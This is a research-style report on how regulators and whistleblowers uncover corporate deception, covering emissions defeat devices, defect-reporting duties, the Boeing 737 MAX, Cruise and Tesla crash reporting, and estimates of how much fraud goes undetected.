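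In 2021 a federal appeals court refused to presume that bondholders who had brought their own suit against Volkswagen had relied on the company's honesty. Courts sometimes presume this when a case is mainly about facts a company hid, because investors can't prove that they relied on something they were never told. The bondholders' complaint also listed many false statements, so they had to prove that they had relied on those statements. Some investors can therefore find it harder to sue a company that made many false statements than one that only hid a fact.

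### Did the industry learn?

Volkswagen had been in trouble with the EPA before, and it was not the first manufacturer to cheat on emissions. It paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle a case about defeat devices in four of its 1973 models, and $1.1 million in 2005 for failing to promptly report a faulty oxygen sensor, according to Carder and colleagues. In the 1990s General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines polluted more whenever the air conditioning was on, which it never was during the official test. GM paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

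In 1998, in the largest early case, seven makers of truck engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled claims that software in about 1.3 million engines saved fuel at steady highway speeds by letting nitrogen oxide emissions rise. They paid $83.4 million in penalties, or about $64 an engine, and agreed to spend far more on cleaner engines and research. The settlements also led to regular road testing of trucks, for which West Virginia University developed portable equipment. Its engineers later used that experience to test Volkswagen's cars. But regulators did not require similar road tests for passenger cars, and Volkswagen introduced its diesel software in the United States a decade after the settlements.

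The cases since Volkswagen's suggest that the size of its punishment did not persuade everyone to stop.

| Company | Settled | What the US government alleged | Main US penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler | 2019 and 2022 | Undisclosed software in about 100,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups | $305 million civil penalty; later a guilty plea and about $300 million |
| Daimler | 2020 | Undisclosed software in about 250,000 Mercedes cars and vans | $875 million civil penalty |
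| Cummins | 2024 | Defeat devices in about 630,000 pickup engines and undisclosed software in another 330,000 | $1.675 billion civil penalty |
| Hino | 2025 | False test data for more than 105,000 truck engines | More than $1.6 billion in total; guilty plea; five-year ban on importing its diesel engines |

Many of these vehicles went on sale before September 2015, so their makers could not have learned from Volkswagen's case when they designed them. Regulators also searched much harder afterwards, so a rise in cases may partly reflect better detection. Cummins is harder to excuse, because it had settled in 1998 and the government's allegations about its pickup engines ran to the 2023 model year, long after Volkswagen's guilty plea.

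Engineers at Hino, a Japanese truck maker owned by Toyota, altered emissions test results and sometimes invented results for tests they had never run, so the company did not need software to detect when an engine was being tested. This worked for years because the regulator relied on the manufacturer's data. A road test can show that such an engine pollutes too much, but investigators need the company's records to prove that someone falsified the results.

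Fiat Chrysler also misled its investors. In February 2016 it announced that an internal review had confirmed its diesels complied with the emissions rules. The SEC found that the company had not disclosed the review's narrow scope, and that the review had not covered every way the cars might break the rules. Fiat Chrysler paid $9.5 million in 2020 without admitting or denying the findings.

### Tests that a manufacturer cannot predict

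On 25 September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests to look for defeat devices, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) records. It did not say what those tests would be. CARB announced similar plans the same day. A manufacturer can build software to recognise a test's pattern of speeds only if it knows the pattern beforehand. The same reasoning applies to AI tests that developers can study in advance.

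The new tests produced results within weeks. In a letter to Volkswagen on 2 November, CARB (2015) described screening an Audi and a Volkswagen with larger, 3-litre engines, using a new approach alongside the standard test. The EPA accused the company of using software that switched to a dirtier mode one second after the first part of the standard test would normally have ended. Volkswagen initially denied this, but less than three weeks later it told regulators that the problem affected every 3-litre diesel from the 2009 to 2016 model years, according to CARB. The EPA's expanded testing also exposed Fiat Chrysler.

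These results are good evidence that unpredictable tests can find existing cheats, but weaker evidence that such tests prevent new ones. Regulators still needed the companies to explain what the software did, or had to study it themselves. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method that lets governments and outside researchers look for suspicious changes in emissions by testing the vehicle, without access to its code. Such tests can show that a car behaves differently on the road, but they may not show whether the difference is illegal.

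An ICCT (2014) study of 15 modern diesel cars, covering 97 trips, found average nitrogen oxide emissions of about seven times the European limit. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and their average emissions were more than six times that limit, according to the University of Michigan's college of arts and sciences (LSA).

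Since 2017 new European models have had to pass an emissions test on public roads, using portable equipment. The first version allowed them to emit about twice the laboratory limit, and the EU later tightened it. Roadside sensors have since recorded far lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier cars. Part of the improvement came from better emission controls, which laboratory limits alone had not made manufacturers fit. But the road test covers only set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer could still build a car that pollutes more outside them.

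### What counts as a defeat device?

European and American law define a defeat device in almost the same words, but the ICCT explained in 2016 that they differed in what manufacturers had to disclose and in the consequences of not disclosing it. European carmakers mostly did not deny that their software reduced emission controls on the road, but argued that the exemption for protecting the engine allowed this. European regulators did not have a list of each car's devices, as American regulators did, so they had approved cars without knowing what the manufacturers were treating as exempt.

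In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled on Volkswagen software that reduced emission controls when the air was colder than 15°C or warmer than 33°C. It held that the software was a defeat device, because such temperatures are normal in much of Europe, and that the exemption could not cover a device that would operate for most of the year.

An English judge took a much narrower view in July 2026, in a case brought on behalf of about 1.6 million claimants. The trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. According to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), Lady Justice Cockerill held that the claimants had to prove an intentional or otherwise impermissible purpose of making the car behave differently when it detected the test. Showing that emission controls worked less well on the road was not enough. She found no defeat device in the Ford, Renault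 and Nissan samples, but found one in some Mercedes cars and another in some Peugeot-Citroën cars.

The choice of definition decided most of the case. The judge also concluded that, under a broader definition, every lead manufacturer's cars would have contained defeat devices, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Alta corte rechaza la mayoría de las reclamaciones de dieselgate*, a Spanish-language news report. Like the scienter requirement in American securities fraud, her test requires claimants to prove what people at the company were trying to do. The American disclosure rule does not require that proof.

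Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports that lawyers for the claimants called the ruling significantly narrower than the law elsewhere in Europe and said they might appeal. The drivers who won on the legal question still had to prove a loss. The judge had found that the Mercedes device, which the company removed in a December 2015 update, did not make the emission controls less effective. Mercedes later argued that it owed its customers nothing because they had suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

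US criminal enforcement has weakened since Hino pleaded guilty in early 2025. In November 2025, President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had gone to prison for disabling emission controls on diesel trucks. In January 2026, the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with vehicles' on-board diagnostic systems, though it would still pursue civil cases. The change mainly helps mechanics and parts sellers who alter vehicles after sale. A manufacturer that lies to the EPA to get a certificate can still be prosecuted for fraud or false statements, as Volkswagen and Hino were.

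## How do product-safety agencies deal with firms that hide defects?

No American agency has to approve a dehumidifier or a home battery before it goes on sale, and carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. The government therefore depends on manufacturers to report dangerous defects, and failing to report one is itself an offence.

### The duty to report bad news

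The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household goods. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to "immediately inform" the agency of possible safety problems, even if no one has been hurt. They must report when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

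CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2018) defines "immediately" as within 24 hours of a company obtaining reportable information. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, ordinarily for no more than 10 working days. The agency also allows up to five working days for an employee who understands the information to pass it to the person responsible for reporting. If an engineer at a battery company reads about a suspicious fire on a Monday, the report is ordinarily due within about three weeks, and much sooner if the danger is already clear.

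Once the 10 days allowed for investigation are up, the CPSC treats the company as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found. Civil penalties require a "knowing" violation, but the law treats a company as knowing what a reasonable person in its position would have known, so it isn't protected if its executives avoid asking about product fires.

Late reporting is much easier to punish than fraud, which requires proof of scienter (a culpable state of mind). To prove that a report was late, the government mainly needs the date a competent employee received the information and the date the company told the agency. The company can still argue that the information was too weak to require a report, and the dispute is usually about this. But the agency does not have to prove that the product was defective. Criminal penalties are harder to win because they require a knowing and wilful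 violation.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. Congress strengthened its powers in the TREAD Act of 2000, after investigators linked failing Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, to more than 100 deaths. Ford had already replaced such tyres in other countries without telling NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting*, the act requires large carmakers to report claims of death and injury every quarter, along with counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims. They must also report foreign recalls within five days. The agency can use these reports to look for signs of a defect before the company admits to it.

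Since 2021 NHTSA has also required reports of crashes involving automated driving. Its current order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers cars that drive themselves and cars whose software steers and brakes while a human supervises.

| What the company must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Possible hazard in a consumer product | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion | 24 hours, after a short investigation if needed |
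| Safety defect in a vehicle | The carmaker determines that the defect exists | Five working days |
| Early-warning data on vehicles | Nothing; the duty is routine | Mostly every quarter |
| Serious crash with driving software on | Notice of the crash from any source | Five calendar days |
| Lesser crash of a self-driving vehicle | Notice of the crash from any source | 15th of the following month |

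A carmaker can put off the deadline for reporting a defect by delaying its own decision that one exists, so NHTSA also starts the five days once the company should have known. The crash order avoids this problem by tying the duty to report to events. A press report or a lawsuit counts as notice, whether or not the company has verified it. The order also covers any crash in which the software was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds, so a company cannot avoid reporting by having the software switch off just before impact.

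### When an early report is wrong

Companies object that a report written within days of an accident is bound to be incomplete. Engineers may not have recovered the vehicle's data, and witnesses may disagree. If the government punished every mistake, lawyers would cut each report to the minimum, and the agency would learn less.

A company reporting to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) may deny that its product is defective, but it must correct and add to its full report as it learns more. Under the crash-reporting order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a company that lacks some information must say why, send what it has and update the report later. According to the CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*, the agency generally keeps reports confidential unless it sues, reaches a settlement or publishes a safety finding. The agency also says that many reports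 lead to no corrective action. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes most of the contents of crash reports.

People who make honest mistakes also get some protection from criminal charges. Under the U.S. Code, a person who deliberately misleads NHTSA about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone faces up to 15 years in prison. But a rule reproduced by FindLaw, a legal reference site, protects people who correct an improper report within 30 days if they did not know that the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident.

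None of these allowances covers a fact that the company already had when it filed. In most disputes over an incomplete report, investigators can therefore ask what the company's staff knew that day, and internal messages often have exact timestamps. Lateness is even easier to establish, because a report is late whatever the reason for the delay. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

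### GM, Takata and Gree

General Motors sold millions of small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. GM engineers knew before the first of these cars went on sale that the switch did not meet the company's specification. In 2006 one of them approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, which later misled GM's own investigators.

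The change came to light through a lawsuit by the parents of Brooke Melton, a Georgia nurse who died in a 2010 crash. An engineer working for their lawyer compared switches from different years and found that they differed. GM began its recall in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

In May 2014, only three months after its ignition-switch recall began, GM paid NHTSA $35 million for reporting the defect late. This was the most the law then allowed, but it was tiny for a company of GM's size. The criminal investigation took much longer. In September 2015, GM forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement and accepted a monitor for three years. It admitted that it had known since about spring 2012 that the switch could stop airbags from inflating, and that it had failed to tell NHTSA for some 20 months. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

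The early-warning system did not stop GM either. NHTSA staff considered a formal investigation in 2007 and decided against it, partly because they did not understand that the airbags lost power when the ignition switch slipped. The agency had reports of airbags failing to inflate, but it needed GM's engineering knowledge to explain them.

Takata, a Japanese supplier of airbag inflators, deceived carmakers and, through them, the regulator. Its inflators could explode and spray metal at the driver. From about 2000 to 2015, its staff removed or altered bad test results in reports to carmakers, which relied on those reports when choosing parts. The inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States. Honda began recalling cars in 2008, but the scale of the problem became clear only in 2014, after more deaths and press investigations.

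NHTSA imposed a $70 million penalty on the airbag maker Takata in 2015, with another $130 million due if the company broke the terms of the settlement. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud and agreed to pay $1 billion, made up of a $25 million criminal fine, $850 million for carmakers and $125 million for injured people. It filed for bankruptcy within months, so a larger fine would have taken money from the people it had harmed. The United States also charged three Takata executives, but they were in Japan and have not stood trial in America.

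Gree, a Chinese appliance maker, is the best example of criminal punishment for not reporting a defect. Its dehumidifiers could overheat and catch fire, and the company linked them to more than 450 fires. Two executives who ran its American sales business, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, learned of the danger in 2012 but kept selling the machines and did not report the problem for at least six months. Gree paid a $15.45 million civil penalty in 2016. In 2021 it agreed to a $91 million criminal resolution, in which its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to failing to report. This was the first corporate criminal case under the Consumer Product Safety Act.

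In 2023, a Los Angeles jury convicted Chu and Loh of failing to report a product defect but acquitted them of wire fraud. In 2025, a judge sentenced each to more than three years in prison. The jury heard the same evidence on both charges, so the verdict supports the view that a failure to report is easier to prove than fraud.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Unlike household goods, new aircraft models need certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly them. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification and entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

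Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' input. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would act only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. Engineers later extended it to the low speeds at which an aircraft flies after every take-off. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, discovered the change in a simulator and messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators.

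Forkner dealt with the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the FAA staff who decide how much training pilots need for a new model. The Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud this group (*Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy*, 2021). The group believed that MCAS hardly mattered to ordinary flying, so it left the system out of its final report. Manuals and training materials then left it out too (JURIST, *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy*, 2021). Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator.

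The deception's role in causing the crashes is less certain. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the victims' families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that proper training would have prevented both. The trial judge agreed that Boeing's lies had directly harmed the people on board. But Fortune (2024) notes that the Ethiopian pilots, unlike those in Indonesia, knew about the software and still could not control the aircraft after a faulty sensor activated the software. Better training might have helped them, but the design itself was dangerous.

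#### Employees who certify for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a modern airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who examine and approve designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees. They know the aircraft well, but they have to judge their own employer's work. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

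The FAA had delegated much of the approval of MCAS to Boeing, so few people at the agency had followed the changes closely enough to notice that the company's description was out of date. This made the lie in the criminal case harder to catch, but delegation did not cause it, because Boeing lied to the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which consisted of the government's own staff. A law passed in December 2020 required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and gave the FAA a say in who does the delegated work.

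Boeing apparently continued to pressure safety officials. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine the company $3.1 million for safety violations that included interfering with the officials' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The agency said a Boeing employee had pressed one of these officials to approve an aircraft that the official believed did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

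#### Five years of criminal proceedings

Boeing settled the criminal charge in January 2021 with a deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion. DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021) reports that $1.77 billion of this was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the families of the dead. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

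The agreement did not require a corporate monitor. According to PubKGroup, a legal news publisher, prosecutors had concluded that the misconduct came from particular individuals and was not pervasive, even though Boeing had been slow to cooperate. Boeing blamed two low-level employees. Prosecutors charged one of them, Forkner, whose lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

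On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. Workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts holding it in place. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper fraud-prevention programme. Without the accident, prosecutors might well have dropped the charge on schedule, because nobody independent was inside the company to report to them on the programme.

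Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, objecting to how the government planned to choose the monitor and to the court having no role in the choice. After a change of administration, prosecutors stopped asking for a guilty plea. Under a new agreement in May 2025, Boeing would pay another $243.6 million fine, pay $444.5 million to the families, and spend $455 million on compliance and safety. It would hire its own consultant instead of accepting a monitor.

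O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He said he had no power to refuse dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026) and declined to reconsider in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

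Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). Forkner's acquittal gives that argument some support, but Boeing was in a weaker position than Forkner because it had admitted the facts in the 2021 agreement and had been ready to plead guilty in 2024. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the new deal; 31 families asked the appeals court to revive the case. Boeing ended up with no conviction and no monitor. It had breached the 2021 agreement within three years, though one case can't show whether such settlements generally prevent repeat offences.

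The SEC had a simpler case, which it brought under the parts of Section 17(a) that require only negligence. It alleged that after the first crash Boeing assured the public that the 737 MAX was as safe as any aircraft, although engineers were already redesigning MCAS and an internal review had found that it was a continuing safety problem. After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said there had been no gaps in the certification process, despite having seen evidence to the contrary. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

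Private investors have had less success. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit ruled that shareholders suing Boeing over the alleged concealment had not met the standard for proceeding as a class, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

### Software that drives

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet, because its software had misclassified the collision.

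By the morning after the crash, Cruise's staff knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but the written report they sent to NHTSA that day did not mention it. In meetings with regulators, they played a video of the crash and did not describe what happened after the first impact. A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. It concluded that staff had intended to rely on the video to show the dragging, and that a poor internet connection may have stopped some regulators from seeing all of it. The firm blamed bad judgement and hostility towards regulators, and found no plan to deceive.

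Saying that the report was an early one is a weak defence for Cruise, because the company already knew its car had dragged a pedestrian when it filed, and it left this out of a later report too. Cruise eventually admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
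| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and closer reporting |
| Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business that was costing GM well over $1 billion a year. Losing its permits hurt it far more. California suspended them 22 days after the crash, citing both safety and misrepresentation, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and GM stopped funding the taxi business a year later. California could act so quickly because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate, just as Volkswagen had needed the EPA's permission to sell cars.

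Tesla's dispute over crash data reached a jury. In 2019 a Tesla running Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for his dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road.

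A Tesla recorded a crash and sent the data to the company's servers within minutes. For years Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it could not find the data. An expert hired by the lawyers recovered it from the car's computer, and it showed what the software had detected before the impact. The lawyers accused Tesla of hiding evidence, while Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

In August 2025 the jury held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The claims concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so the verdict does not settle whether Tesla deliberately withheld data. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. NHTSA's crash reports record that driving software was on and what damage followed, but they would not have supplied the detailed data needed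 to work out why the software failed to brake.

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of false advertising for calling its software "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" when both systems needed constant human supervision. Tesla replied that it had always told drivers to pay attention. In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing first.

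Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving", and it then stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The department announced in February 2026 that it would not impose a suspension. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding that it had broken the law.

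## Who uncovers corporate deception, and how much is never found?

University engineers helped expose Volkswagen, a short seller helped expose Nikola, and former laboratory staff helped expose Theranos. These cases are famous, so they may not be typical.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied a much larger set of cases. They started with 2,171 shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They removed weak suits, mainly those that judges dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to identify who first revealed the problem.

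In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or directors made the disclosure. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
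| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes catching fraud, together exposed no more cases than employees did. The figure for short sellers is partly a guess, because only five short sellers had openly revealed a fraud. The researchers credited short sellers with 17 more cases because bets against the company's shares had jumped just before the news came out. Almost all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so strictly speaking, the frauds are alleged.

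Employees are good at uncovering deception because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it. But among employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

### The frauds that nobody found

Studying exposed frauds doesn't show how many stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of large listed American companies.

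Enron's fraud became public in late 2001 and destroyed the reputation of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to search the old accounts because investors would blame them for anything they missed. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for fraud among Andersen's clients. Hardly anyone had expected Andersen to collapse, so clients that were cheating had no time to stop and clean up their accounts first.

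The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. On the measures they trusted most, such misconduct surfaced about three times as often among the former Andersen clients.

Suppose 10 in every 100 companies were committing fraud, both among Andersen's clients and elsewhere. If the extra scrutiny exposed all 10 among Andersen's clients, and ordinary scrutiny exposed about three elsewhere, then ordinary scrutiny catches roughly a third of frauds. The researchers estimate this detection rate at 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

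In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out. If those were a third of the total, about 10% of companies were committing fraud (3.39% ÷ 0.332). On this estimate, two frauds stay hidden for every one found. The confidence interval for the total is 7% to 14% of companies.

The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they had cheated one and a half times as often, the detection rate would be about 0.5 and the total would fall to about 7%. Dyck and colleagues tested this assumption with eight measures of misconduct and warning signs from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. The difference in detected fraud between the groups had also largely disappeared by 2004 to 2006, which suggests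 it came from the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients.

The second assumption is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. It surely did not, so this assumption makes the estimate understate how common fraud was. If a fifth of their frauds stayed hidden, the true detection rate would be about 0.27, and almost 13% of large companies would have been committing fraud.

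The 0.33 detection rate comes from accounting misstatements and frauds that auditors helped to expose, but the 3.39% covers securities fraud of every kind. The detection rate for securities fraud suits alone was 0.47, which gives a total of about 7%. The researchers prefer the lower rate because their second assumption fails badly for lies unrelated to the accounts, such as concealed price-fixing, which a new auditor is unlikely to notice.

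Financial accounts don't reveal most lies about technology. A new auditor can check a battery company's revenue against its bank statements, but the accounts won't show that its cells overheat. No event like Andersen's collapse has forced hundreds of technology companies to open their test records to new inspectors at once, so the share of these lies that stays hidden is unknown, and the estimate of two in three may not apply to them.

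### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

Auditors have better access to a company's records than anyone else outside it, yet they exposed only about a tenth of the frauds in the earlier study. One reason is that the company is their client. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where someone else revealed it. Dyck and colleagues also found no clear evidence that exposing a fraud won an auditor new clients.

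The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required independent directors, rather than managers, to hire a listed company's auditor. The share of exposed frauds that auditors uncovered then rose from 6% to 24%. But the 24% represents only nine of 38 cases, and the act made several other changes, so the rise is weak evidence for any single reform.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives much stronger evidence. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions on three visits a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements usually cost, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

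*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a different auditing system that the researchers and the regulator tested for two years. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers chose 233 at random for the new system, according to 3ie, which funds and reviews studies of development programmes. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

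The new system changed four things:

- The experimenters assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
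- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Late in the second year, the same agencies also back-checked some of the plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Misreporting was especially bad for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%.

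Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. Honest audits might have changed little if the regulator had been unwilling to punish anyone.

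This is good evidence that auditors slant their reports when the company they audit chooses and pays them, and that different incentives can largely stop it. It does not show which of the four changes reduced the slanting, because the researchers introduced them together. If auditors had been paid centrally but without back-checks, they might just have been paid more for inventing readings.

A company that tests AI models has a similar reason to be lenient if the developer can decline to hire it again. Copying Gujarat's system would require someone to repeat a sample of the tests and get comparable results, which is harder when testing AI models than when measuring smoke.

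### Paying insiders to report

Money seems to persuade employees to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. These "qui tam" suits are especially useful in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied but only 14% of those in other industries. The healthcare figure rests on seven of 17 cases, but the difference persisted after controlling for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was.

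In the sample, a smaller share of suits was frivolous in healthcare than in other industries, which suggests that rewards did not attract more false accusations.

Congress later created similar rewards for tips to the SEC and to NHTSA, the vehicle-safety agency.

| Programme | What the insider must help to prove | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Fraud against the federal government | 15 to 30% of the money recovered |
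| SEC, since 2010 | Securities violations with penalties above $1 million | 10 to 30% of the money collected |
| NHTSA, since 2015 | Vehicle-safety violations with penalties above $1 million | 10 to 30% of the money collected |

By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 400 whistleblowers. Its largest award, in 2023, was almost $279 million. But most people who send a tip get nothing. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 individuals.

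NHTSA made its first whistleblower award in November 2021, to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer in South Korea. He had reported in 2016 that Hyundai and its sister company Kia were too slow to recall cars with engines that could fail. The companies paid $81 million in penalties, and Kim received just over $24 million, the maximum share of 30%. Hyundai had fired him and accused him of leaking trade secrets.

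#### Ranbaxy's invented drug tests

The case of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of cheap generic drugs, shows that an insider can reveal what an inspector might miss. To sell a generic drug in the United States, a manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data showing that the drug works like the original and stays stable on the shelf.

In 2004 Dinesh Thakur managed research information at Ranbaxy, and his boss asked him to check the data behind the company's drug applications. Thakur's team found that colleagues had altered or invented test results for many drugs in many countries. His boss presented the findings to a committee of the board and soon resigned. Thakur left in 2005 and wrote to the FDA under a false name.

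Thakur could tell investigators which records to ask for and how the company had falsified them, but the case still took eight years. The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's factories in 2006 and barred more than 30 of its drugs from import in 2008. In May 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including making false statements to the FDA. Ranbaxy admitted that it had run some stability tests weeks or months after the dates it reported. It had also run tests within days of each other when they should have been months apart.

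Ranbaxy paid $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Thakur received about $48.6 million because government health programmes had bought the drugs and he had sued under the False Claims Act. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

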